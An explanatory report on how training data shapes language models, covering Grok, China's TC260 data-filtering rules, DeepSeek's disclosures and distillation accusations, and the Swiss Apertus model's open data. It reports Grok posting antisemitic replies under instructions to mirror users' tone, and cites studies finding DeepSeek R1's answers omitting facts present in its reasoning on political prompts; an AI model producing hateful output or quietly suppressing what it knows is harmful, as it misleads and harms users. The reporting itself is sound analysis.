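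The new errors would also be harder for a model to overcome in training, because one model tends to make the same mistake everywhere, while people's mistakes on the web often contradict one another. On contested political subjects, where Musk most wanted changes, there may be no agreed answer to check the rewriting against.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which had restored some old instructions for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. Those instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist posts in threads where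 users had tagged it.

The replies came in a burst after the update, which fits this explanation. But the timing isn't a clean test, because xAI restricted Grok's replies during the episode and launched a new model, Grok 4, a day later.

Musk blamed the training data as well. He wrote that several hours of adjusting the instructions had not fixed Grok's political swings, because too much "garbage" was coming in through the underlying model, and that xAI would choose the data for a later model more selectively. Musk may well be partly right, since an instruction to be blunt contains no Nazi slogans and Grok must have learned about them somewhere else. But the source wasn't necessarily posts from X, because extremist text probably survives even in filtered web corpora such as Dolma.

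Posts can also influence Grok without being in its training data, because it searches X and the web while it writes an answer. The same month, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched online because it didn't have one, and found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler".

xAI could test what the data contributed by giving the July instructions and the same threads to two versions of Grok, one trained with posts from X and one without. No such test is public. The available evidence suggests that the instructions were the trigger, but it doesn't show what role training on X's posts played.

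### Whether training on posts changes a model

Experiments on smaller models show that social media text can have measurable effects. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues continued training four finished chatbots, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter. One set contained short posts with many likes and replies, while the control set contained longer posts with few. The researchers kept the amount of text equal and varied the proportion of short, popular posts.

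As that proportion rose from 0% to 100%, one model's score on school science questions fell from 74.9 to 57.2 when it answered with step-by-step reasoning. Its score on a test of finding the most common words in a long text fell from 84.4 to 52.3. The models increasingly skipped steps in their reasoning. Further training on clean data and instructions helped but did not fully restore their abilities.

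These effects are large, but both sets of posts came from the same network, so the experiment is good evidence that the kind of post matters, not that posts in general are harmful. The experiment also used finished models and trained them on the posts last. Grok 4.5 trained on more than 10 trillion tokens from many sources, and its developer then fine-tuned it, so any effect on it could be much weaker.

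Li and colleagues mixed 4chan posts into a small model's training data from the start, so their experiment is closer to real pretraining. The posts made the model more toxic before any correction. Because 4chan is far more extreme than X, the increase they measured is probably near the upper end of what the same proportion of X posts would cause.

Xing and colleagues found that a post's popularity predicted the damage to a model trained on it better than its length did. xAI is well placed to use that result because X records every post's likes and replies, which a rival that scraped the text might not have. Filtering out short viral posts would take little computing power, but it would also remove much of what people on X read and leave Grok with a less accurate picture of how they talk.

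## DeepSeek and China's rules on training data

European regulators have asked whether X and Meta may train on people's posts. China's rules also cover the content of training text. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to check its data against a list of banned content, some of it political. These rules apply to DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that runs a chatbot and releases its models' weights for anyone to download.

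Two documents set out the checks. The first, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, comes from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Companies that register a chatbot with the authorities assess it against this document and submit the results. The second, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard from China's market regulator and standards agency that took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek is one of the organisations that helped draft it.

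Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard when its AI companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. If a developer does comply, users abroad are affected too, because the models they download were trained without the text the developer removed.

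### The 5% test for each source

A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. Before collecting from it, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from that source. After collecting, the developer checks another sample and must not train on the source if the share exceeds 5%. The developer can check samples manually, with keywords or with classifiers.

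Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from each of two websites that have 200,000 pages each. The first is the health site with the wart page, and the second publishes news and opinion. The figures are invented, and each page counts once.

| Pages in the sample with banned content | Health site | News and opinion site |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual or violent | 9 | 12 |
| Hateful or discriminatory | 3 | 8 |
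| Infringing copyright or privacy | 6 | 4 |
| Calling for Taiwan's independence | 0 | 41 |
| Total | 18 (1.8%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The news site fails only because of its political pages, without which its share would be 2.4%. The developer loses the whole site, including about 187,000 pages with nothing banned on them, much as it would if it used a list of blocked addresses. The health site passes, but the developer still has to filter its pages.

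Neither document sets a sample size for this test. A site where 6.5% of the content is banned would pass about 3% of the time with a sample of 1,000 pages, and about 36% of the time with a sample of 100.

The result also depends on what the developer treats as the source. Suppose the developer gets the same news site as part of an open dataset of 10 million pages, and 2% of the other pages contain banned content. Overall, 2.1% of the dataset's pages contain banned content, so the whole dataset passes, including the news site.

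The rules on provenance are fairly strict. Developers must keep records of what they crawl and may not copy pages that robots.txt disallows. They need contracts for commercial data and records of users' permission to use their chats. They must combine any foreign text "reasonably" with domestic text, and the rules count text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign. TC260 also barred any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The national standard's section on training data has no such clause, so developers might now be able to use a blocked site if it passes the 5% test.

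### What the rules ban

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content. The table groups them and compares them with the filters described in earlier sections.

| Banned content | Nearest Western equivalent |
|---|---|
| Promotion of violence, obscenity, pornography or ethnic hatred | Toxicity filters |
| Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or anything else | Toxicity filters, in part |
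| Promotion of terrorism or extremism | Toxicity filters, in part |
| Breaches of copyright, trade secrets, privacy, reputation and similar rights | Copyright and privacy measures |
| "False and harmful" information, and anything else the law prohibits | No close equivalent |
| Incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system | None |
| Harm to national security, interests or image | None |
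| Separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | None |

Only the last three rows are plainly political. A calm and accurate report on a government failure would usually pass a toxicity filter but could still harm China's image. Some of the shared categories can also be political in practice. For example, one labeller might classify an article about an ethnic minority's grievances as journalism and another as separatism.

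### Checking the finished corpus

After filtering, the developer tests the training data in two ways:

- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of banned content.
- Keywords and classifiers check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

TC260 tells developers to remove all illegal and unhealthy information, but the test allows 160 items in 4,000 to contain it. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents could pass with 40 million that contain banned content.

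The documents don't explain why the automated check has the higher pass mark. One possible reason is that classifiers miss a lot of bad data. If 4% of a corpus is bad and the classifier catches half of it, it will flag only 2% of the corpus. But a developer can easily pass the automated check by removing everything its classifier flags and then testing the remainder with the same classifier. The score will be close to 100% no matter what the classifier missed. The manual check of 4,000 items is therefore more informative.

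The keyword list should contain at least 10,000 terms, and developers should update it at least weekly. It should include at least 200 terms for each of eight risks that the rules group under "socialist core values", which include the political categories, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500 terms, which leaves most of the list to the developer. Dodge and colleagues could measure what Google's list had removed from C4 because the list was public. The Chinese documents do not give the words, so nobody can make the same measurement from the standard alone.

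The rules are tighter for fine-tuning. If a check of a batch of labelled answers finds any banned content, the developer must discard the whole batch. At least one reviewer must approve each answer written for safety training. TC260 told developers to give labellers "adequate and reasonable time" for each task, but the national standard's rules on managing labellers omit this.

### What DeepSeek discloses

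DeepSeek has published a general statement on how it trains its models. Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, reports that the statement appeared as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. The company says it uses filters to remove "hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, or potential infringement". Its report on DeepSeek-V3 had not mentioned filtering for harm, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier.

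None of the items on DeepSeek's list is openly political. But the company promises to comply with the law and helped draft a standard that names subversion and separatism, so it may well filter for them without saying so. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, the report on another Chinese model, is a little more direct. It describes using a model to look for "policy-prohibited data", though the report does not list the policies.

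In April, DeepSeek (2026) issued a model card for its V4 models that repeats parts of the earlier statement almost word for word and leaves out others.

| | General statement | V4 model card |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data and licensed data | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of personal information | Yes | Yes |
| Question-answer pairs from its own research team, a few based on users' input | Yes | Yes |
| Filters for hate speech, pornography and violence | Yes | No |
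| Review of the data for bias | Yes | No |
| Special data for safety training | Yes | No |
| Users' right to opt out of training | Yes | No |
| Number of tokens, names of datasets or name of crawler | No | No |

The omissions do not mean that DeepSeek stopped doing these things. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives one of the missing figures, more than 32 trillion tokens, and says that mathematics and code remain core parts of the data. Its section on data construction describes filters to remove machine-made pages but none to remove toxic or political text.

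Outsiders know even less about DeepSeek's suppliers and labellers. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero points for disclosing its crawler's name, its licensed sources or the people who produce its data. The report quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3's base model on "plain web pages and e-books", but does not say where the e-books came from. Whether a developer bought or pirated its books can affect its legal liability, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

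### Political omissions in Chinese models

Chinese chatbots leave out political material. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 seldom refused outright, and more often dropped critical language or used terms common in official outlets such as the *People's Daily*. Its written reasoning and final answer differed most on political prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called for people to mobilise.

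China's tests for finished chatbots may encourage this. Under TC260-003, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a second sample, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything about Chinese politics, so a model that answers in approved language has an advantage.

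The omissions could come from filtered pretraining data, from fine-tuning or from a filter on the running service. There is decent evidence that a service filter is not the whole explanation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and others, who found that R1's political refusals persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its output. If R1's reasoning contains a fact that its answer leaves out, filtered pretraining data can't explain that omission, because the model produced the fact in its reasoning.

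*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of later training. The researchers took the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained it until its internal activations matched those of the finished chatbot on harmless text. They then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. Of all the groups of prompts tested, sensitive political prompts about China produced the largest difference. With Meta's Llama 2, the same procedure produced a smaller difference on those prompts than on harmless ones.

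This suggests that Qwen's later training introduced at least some of the sensitivity, although the paper does not say that Alibaba did it deliberately. The comparison does not help detect a pretraining filter, because the base model and the chatbot share the same pretraining data, and any page Alibaba had removed would be missing for both.

The paper also reports that the sensitive prompts ranked in the top 5% of groups for an early DeepSeek base model with 7 billion parameters. Since this is a base model, the cause could be a filter on its pretraining data, or a different mix of Chinese sources with no political filter.

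None of these studies can separate the effect of filtered pretraining data from that of later training. To do so, a researcher would need to pretrain two models, one on data filtered to the Chinese standard and one on unfiltered data, then fine-tune them in the same way. An easier test would be to check whether DeepSeek's base models can describe censored events that its chatbot avoids. If they can, filtering did not remove those facts from the pretraining data.

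A gap in the base model's knowledge would be harder to interpret, because much of the Chinese-language web has already been censored. A developer with no political filter would still collect few pages on some subjects. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse AI safety methods, warns that anyone who manipulates public data can influence models without their developers' knowledge.

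### Text that other models wrote

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do it with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used an early version of R1 to help write training examples for the final version. It becomes a provenance problem when the output comes from a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on building rival products with their models' answers, but the text of an answer doesn't show which model wrote it or how the developer got it.

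A developer can also collect such answers without asking a model for them. In the statement quoted by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek says it included no synthetic data when pretraining V3's base model. But it says it noticed that some web pages it had crawled contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately include any such answers in the last phase of pretraining.

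This is plausible, because people post chatbots' answers all over the web. Those posts also make distillation hard to prove from a model's behaviour. If a DeepSeek model writes like ChatGPT, it may have learned to do so from answers posted on a forum or from answers collected through millions of direct requests to OpenAI.

DeepSeek's newer filters remove some model-written text, mainly to protect quality. For V4, the company removed batches of automatically generated and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by training on other models' output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a filter against model-written text that adds little information, including the output of "less capable models" and poor machine translation. The company treats such text as "implicit duplication" because it mostly rewords what is already in the data. By that standard,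 a good answer from a stronger model could stay in, even though it raises a bigger question about provenance than low-quality text does.

### The accusation against six companies

In April 2026 the White House accused groups based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of extracting billions of tokens from American models.

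The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to how the companies allegedly got access, including through shared subscriptions and proxy services that hid where requests came from. They say DeepSeek used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3 in skills such as legal work, creative writing and answering questions.

Most of these are skills that a model refines in fine-tuning, where a small amount of text has a large effect. A billion tokens would be only 0.007% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3's base model, but about 1,600 times as much text as the written answers that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT.

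The accusation therefore does not directly contradict DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI's answers, which concerns pretraining. It fits less well with the company's claim that its own research team produces its question-answer pairs. But DeepSeek says the team makes them "manually or automatically", and "automatically" could include collecting answers from another company's model.

The advisory says DeepSeek did this between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of 12 models includes two released later, GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, September 2025). DeepSeek could not have used either to train the first R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns in one list. For DeepSeek, they give no sample requests or account records that an outsider could check.

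China rejected the accusation the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry's call for the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance but had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies, and described distillation as a neutral method that American developers also use. The agencies agree with the ministry about the technique, but the ministry did not answer the allegation about proxies and shared accounts.

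The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This could make copying less useful, but it would also create more text of uncertain origin. If a company wrongly suspected an ordinary customer, that customer would get worse answers, and some of those would end up on the web, where crawlers could collect them.

Chinese developers may eventually hold records that could help settle such disputes. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* describes a companion standard from April 2025 that requires developers to record the source of every training sample. For AI-written fine-tuning text, they should also record details of the model that wrote it. DeepSeek released the first R1 three months before that standard, so it may never have made such records for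 the model at the centre of the dispute.

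## Apertus: a model whose training data can be inspected

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus family of language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They name the public datasets they started from and publish the code that filtered them, so anyone with enough storage can rebuild the training text. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check what its filters removed, because the company does not name its datasets.

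EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS announced the first version of the model on 2 September 2025 in a press release, *Apertus*. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. In the technical report, also titled *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) count 1,811 languages in the data and report that about 40% of the text is in languages other than English.

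Version 1.5, released in July 2026, continued the training of both models and added images and audio. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives a total of 17 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. The model card, swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, gives that figure for the larger model and 19 trillion for the smaller one. The detailed figures below are for version 1 because version 1.5 came out before its technical report and the code used to prepare its text data. The institute says it filtered the new data in much the same way as the version 1 data.

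### What each step removed

Most of the text comes from existing collections drawn from Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ and DCLM-Edu supply most of the English, and FineWeb-2 supplies the other languages. Version 1.5 of Apertus adds educational PDFs, legal texts and a web collection from the chip maker Nvidia.

| Step | What the team did | Where it applied | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
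| Opt-outs | Removed sites that block AI crawlers | All web text | About 8% of English, 4% of other languages |
| Personal data | Replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders | Web text, except mathematics | No whole documents |
| Toxicity | Removed the highest-scoring documents | Nine languages, with exemptions | 5% in each language |
| Quality | Kept the highest-scoring documents | 20 languages besides English | 67%, later 90% |
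| Random sampling | Kept a random share | All remaining languages | 67%, later 90% |

The quality filter removed far more text than the opt-outs did. For small languages, the team had too little text to filter by quality, so it kept a random sample to preserve each language's share of the web. Random sampling removes as much text as a quality filter, but it can't favour one dialect or subject over another.

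Removing personal data is the weakest step. The team searched for strings with a recognisable pattern, which names and home addresses lack, so if a newspaper article names a private person and their street, both stay in the training data.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues limited the program code in Apertus's training data to code released under permissive licences. FineWeb-2 also has an open licence, but it covers the collection as a database, and the people who wrote the web pages keep their copyright. Apertus therefore relies on site owners not having objected to the use of ordinary web text.

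The team was stricter with fine-tuning data, rejecting any dataset whose licence forbids commercial use or requires users to share their work on the same terms. To measure the effect on performance, it fine-tuned an unfinished version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, with and without the material that failed the licence check. Averaging the 13 test scores in the technical report gives 46.6% without the licence filter and 43.5% with it. The report itself lists the averages as 44.3% and 41.7%, but those numbers match its scores for a single test of social bias.

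The entire drop comes from two versions of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The average on the other 11 tests barely changed, from 45.5% to 45.6%. The largest fall, from 51.3% to 25.3%, was on the more strictly marked version, so the model may have lost both some knowledge and some ability to give answers in the required form.

### A toxicity filter for nine languages

The toxicity filter covers English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a small classifier for each language, mainly on examples from the project behind *Toxicity of the Commons*. That project scores text for violence and abuse, and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. They counted an example as toxic if any of its scores was above zero. The project uses public-domain text, much of it old, so the classifiers may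 be less reliable on modern web pages.

The team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language, rather than every document above a fixed score. This makes the loss predictable, but the amount removed doesn't depend on how much toxic text there is. Even if the classifier ranked every page perfectly, only about 82% of the removed pages would be toxic if 4.1% of all pages are, which is Mendu and colleagues' broad estimate. At their narrow estimate of 0.2%, only 4% of the removed pages would be toxic.

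Large parts of the corpus never went through this filter:

- **Other languages.** The eight filtered languages besides English make up 53% of the documents in FineWeb-2. Russian, the largest language in that collection, and Japanese are not among them.
- **Educational English text.** The team exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu on the grounds that selecting educational pages had already cleaned them. These two supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion and last 3 trillion tokens of the larger model's training.

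The exemption is risky because earlier tests showed that quality filters can keep most of the text a toxicity filter would flag. Those tests did not cover the educational filters used here, but the data is public, so anyone could run a toxicity classifier over it to check how much toxic text remains.

Both Apertus chatbots are worse at recognising veiled hate speech than the seven models with undisclosed data that the team tested. On ToxiGen, the larger Apertus scored 70.3 and the smaller 80.2, against 84.0 to 87.4 for the others. Filtering slightly weakened this skill in the controlled test on C4, but it is unlikely to be the main cause here, because the smaller model's data went through the same filters and it scored about ten points higher than the larger one.

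### Opt-outs that reach back to 2013

Website owners began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in mid-2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) documented the early spread of these blocks. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) estimated the resulting loss at 5% to 7% of the tokens in C4 and two other large web corpora by April 2024. By January 2025 the loss was 8% in FineWeb-Edu, although some of the difference may be due to the choice of corpus.

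Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it visits a site, so the Apertus team applied later objections to the copies already in the archive:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. It looked for a block on any of 11 named crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, or on all crawlers.
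4. If it found one, it removed everything from that site in every crawl from 2013 to 2024.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 30,000 articles a year, and Common Crawl copies each one on the day it appears, starting in January 2013. The table shows how many articles a dataset ending in December 2024 would contain, depending on what the newspaper did.

| Newspaper's decision | Left if only Common Crawl's own rule applies | Left in Apertus |
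|---|---|---|
| Blocked CCBot at the end of June 2023 | 315,000 | 0 |
| Blocked only GPTBot at the end of June 2023 | 360,000 | 0 |
| Blocked CCBot at the end of June 2023 and lifted the block a year later | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| Blocked GPTBot for the first time in March 2025 | 360,000 | 360,000 |

In the second case, the newspaper had objected to OpenAI's crawler but had not mentioned Common Crawl's. The Apertus team treated that as an objection to AI training in general. The choice matters because site owners block famous crawlers far more often than obscure ones. In Hernández-Cano and colleagues' count of removed English documents, 82% came from sites that blocked GPTBot, 64% from sites that blocked CCBot, 44% from sites that blocked ClaudeBot and 6% from sites that blocked AI2Bot, the crawler of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A developer that checks only for its own crawler's name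 can therefore comply fully with robots.txt and still keep most of this text, especially if its crawler is little known.

The last row shows the main gap in version 1.5. Its text runs to 28 April 2026, but the institute reused the list from January 2025, which omits a site that first blocked a crawler in March 2025. The team also assumed consent when it could not find a site's robots.txt file, so a newspaper that closed in 2020 cannot opt out. The model card says more cautiously that Apertus respects opt-outs "where possible".

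People can also ask the developers to delete personal or copyrighted text. The developers plan to update their filters and release new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to switch to the new version each time, but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

### What honouring opt-outs costs

Fan and colleagues, some of whom also built Apertus, measured how these removals affected performance. They trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, but for one of them they first removed sites that had opted out. On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5% and the filtered model 42.8%. This difference is too small to matter, as is the 0.3-point deficit the filtered model would have if one test, WinoGrande, were excluded.

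They then also removed 1,158 news publishers, to simulate every newspaper opting out. This removed another 4% of the tokens, but the average was still 42.6%. The filtered models did worse on two narrower skills: answering questions about facts from tables and lists, and resisting false statements written to mislead a model.

In a second experiment, the researchers took models trained on filtered text and restored some of the blocked text to the training data for the last part of training. They did this separately for news, medicine, and mathematics and science, using the 50 sites that had lost the most documents. The table shows accuracy on tests in each subject.

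| Text put back | Test | 100 billion tokens: without → with | 1.7 trillion tokens: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 52.9 → 52.5 | 65.1 → 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 53.0 → 54.2 | 52.8 → 54.1 |
| Medicine | Biomedical research | 57.4 → 57.0 | 61.4 → 63.0 |
| Medicine | Public health and science claims | 41.5 → 42.1 | 44.5 → 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | School and college science | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.0 → 90.0 |

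Fan and colleagues regard only the medical result as a real effect. The news text's gain on changing facts seems to be due to chance, because the medical text produced the same gain in the shorter run.

The medical gain was clear only in the model trained for longer. A model that has learned the basics may benefit more from specialist text, in which case the performance lost to opt-outs would grow with training. The larger Apertus has nearly 50 times as many parameters as Fan's models and trained on about nine times as much text as the longer run. Describing the loss as "close to zero" is therefore fair for a small general model but a guess for a large one. The loss could also grow as more sites opt out.

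Developers lose little by honoring opt-outs, partly because much of the blocked text survives on other sites, which also means that opt-outs give publishers little protection. In the unfiltered data, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with an article from *The New York Times*. After filtering, 0.267% still did, so removing the newspaper's own site eliminated only about a quarter of the matches. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished.

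They did have some effect. Given the opening of a *Times* article, the model trained on filtered data reproduced passages from it that were about 8% shorter on average. It also answered 27.5% of questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model.

### How the Goldfish loss limits copying

Because copies get past the opt-out filter, the Apertus team also changed the training itself. With the Goldfish loss, which Hans and others proposed in 2024, a model reads every token but gets no feedback on its predictions for about one in 50:

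loss = average of −ln(*p*) over the unmasked tokens

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The mask has to fall in the same place each time a passage recurs, or the model would eventually learn every token in it. The training software therefore decides whether to mask a token by running the 50 tokens up to that point through a fixed formula.

A 500-token passage has about ten masked tokens. Even if a model had memorised all the others, it would have to guess those ten from context. If it guessed each correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001).

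Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between one and 128 times. They gave the larger model 500 tokens from a passage and compared the next 500 it generated with the original. The overlap (words in common and in the same order) was 17.8% for passages that were not in the training data and 18.8% for those that appeared 128 times. The longest unbroken match was about six tokens for the repeated passages, instead of five. This is strong evidence that Apertus rarely reproduces text that is repeated verbatim in its training data.

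No version of Apertus was trained without the Goldfish loss, so the evidence that the method reduces recitation of training text comes from smaller models. The team trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each with and without the Goldfish loss. The models trained with it recited much less and did about as well on general tests.

The method fails when copies differ slightly. An extra line break changes the 50 preceding tokens, so the mask covers different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn from one copy what is masked in another. Of 10,672 planted passages, the models reproduced 22 with at least 70% overlap. All 22 came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear all over the web in different layouts.

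Song lyrics and news agency reports spread in the same way, so the protection is probably weakest for some of the text most likely to lead to a lawsuit. The institute says in its public summary that the technique "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens, but the 22 failures contradict this.

### Answers from models with undisclosed data

The answers used to fine-tune Apertus are harder to trace to their original sources. To teach the model which answers are better, the team collected answers from Apertus itself and from five Llama and Qwen models, whose training data Meta and Alibaba do not publish. A reward model built on Llama scored the answers to 380,537 ordinary prompts. For 72,698 prompts on controversial subjects, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rated how well each answer followed the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles that the team wrote.

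The team asked 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Excluding neutral replies, 97.3% of responses were in favor of chatbots following its principles. The residents did not rate the judge's verdicts, so the survey is little evidence of how well it applies those principles. Qwen was also used to classify prompts as controversial, and its labels matched human ones 73% of the time. If Qwen3 shares the sensitivity about Chinese politics that researchers found in Qwen2.5, it could pass that on to Apertus. Anyone can download the fine-tuning data to look for such an effect, but people outside Alibaba cannot trace it back to Qwen's training text.

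### How Apertus compares with similar models

The table gives the technical report's scores for chat versions of models released in 2024 and 2025. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, GSM8K tests school mathematics and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training data public? | MMLU | INCLUDE | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Yes | 60.9 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 67.0 |
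| OLMo 2 7B | Yes | 60.0 | 36.3 | 83.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.4 | 53.4 | 84.5 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 79.1 | 60.7 | 89.5 | 95.6 |
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 69.6 | 58.2 | 77.6 | 73.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 77.9 | 52.9 | 88.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 87.5 | 71.9 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 86.6 | 70.0 | 88.6 | 95.4 |

Apertus does best on multilingual tasks. The smaller model matches Llama on INCLUDE, a multilingual benchmark, and both sizes translate better than Llama 3.3 70B between German and Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers. Both are well behind the Llama and Qwen models in mathematics and programming.

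Giving up some training data may have hurt Apertus's performance, but the figures suggest that other causes matter more. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, as saying that giving up data "has consequences on performance". But both sizes of Apertus trained on almost the same text, and on INCLUDE the smaller is level with its Llama counterpart while the larger is nearly 14 points behind. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training, too low. They also skipped the reinforcement learning that most rivals use to improve mathematics and code.

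Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, according to two companies that Swissinfo interviewed. One of them, the Zurich agency Liip, still found that the model's answers strayed too often from the sources it was given. Apertus's developers, ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026), say in their July announcement that it is not meant to compete with private companies' most advanced models.

### Different choices at OLMo and the Common Pile

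Ai2's OLMo models are as open as Apertus, but Ai2 made different choices about languages and licences. Olmo 3's web text is only in English, whereas the Swiss team kept every language in FineWeb-2. This difference probably explains much of why, in the table, OLMo 2 32B beats an Apertus model twice its size on the English exam but loses to it on INCLUDE. Ai2 also accepted more restrictive licences for its fine-tuning data. When the Swiss team reused prompts from OLMo 2's preference data, it dropped two sets whose licences it considered too restrictive, along with items from sources that forbid crawling.

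The Common Pile includes only text that is in the public domain or that its owner has openly licensed, whereas Apertus can use a web page unless the page's owner objects. The Common Pile's rule protects writers much better, because they don't have to know about crawlers to keep their work out. It also leaves much less text to train on. At about four bytes per token, the Common Pile's eight terabytes come to roughly 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of what Apertus first trained on.

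Suppose the health site with the wart page has never granted an open licence, and blocked GPTBot in 2024. Common Crawl's archive still has the page, so a developer that relies on the archive's own rule can train on it. Apertus leaves it out because of the block. The Common Pile would leave it out even without the block, because the page has no open licence.

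## What developers disclose under EU and California law

Apertus's developers publish their training data by choice, which few companies do. The EU and California now require developers to publish at least a summary of their data. The EU's rule covers both open and closed general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. California's law covers generative AI systems that its residents can use.

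### The EU form

The European Commission published the form for these public summaries in July 2025. Developers must use it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and three dates matter:

- **2 August 2025.** Developers must publish a summary for any new model by the day they put it on the EU market.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's AI Office can start enforcing the rule.
- **2 August 2027.** Developers must have published summaries for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

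The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The first part of the form covers the size of the training data. Developers choose one of three bands for each type.

| Type of data | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
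| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

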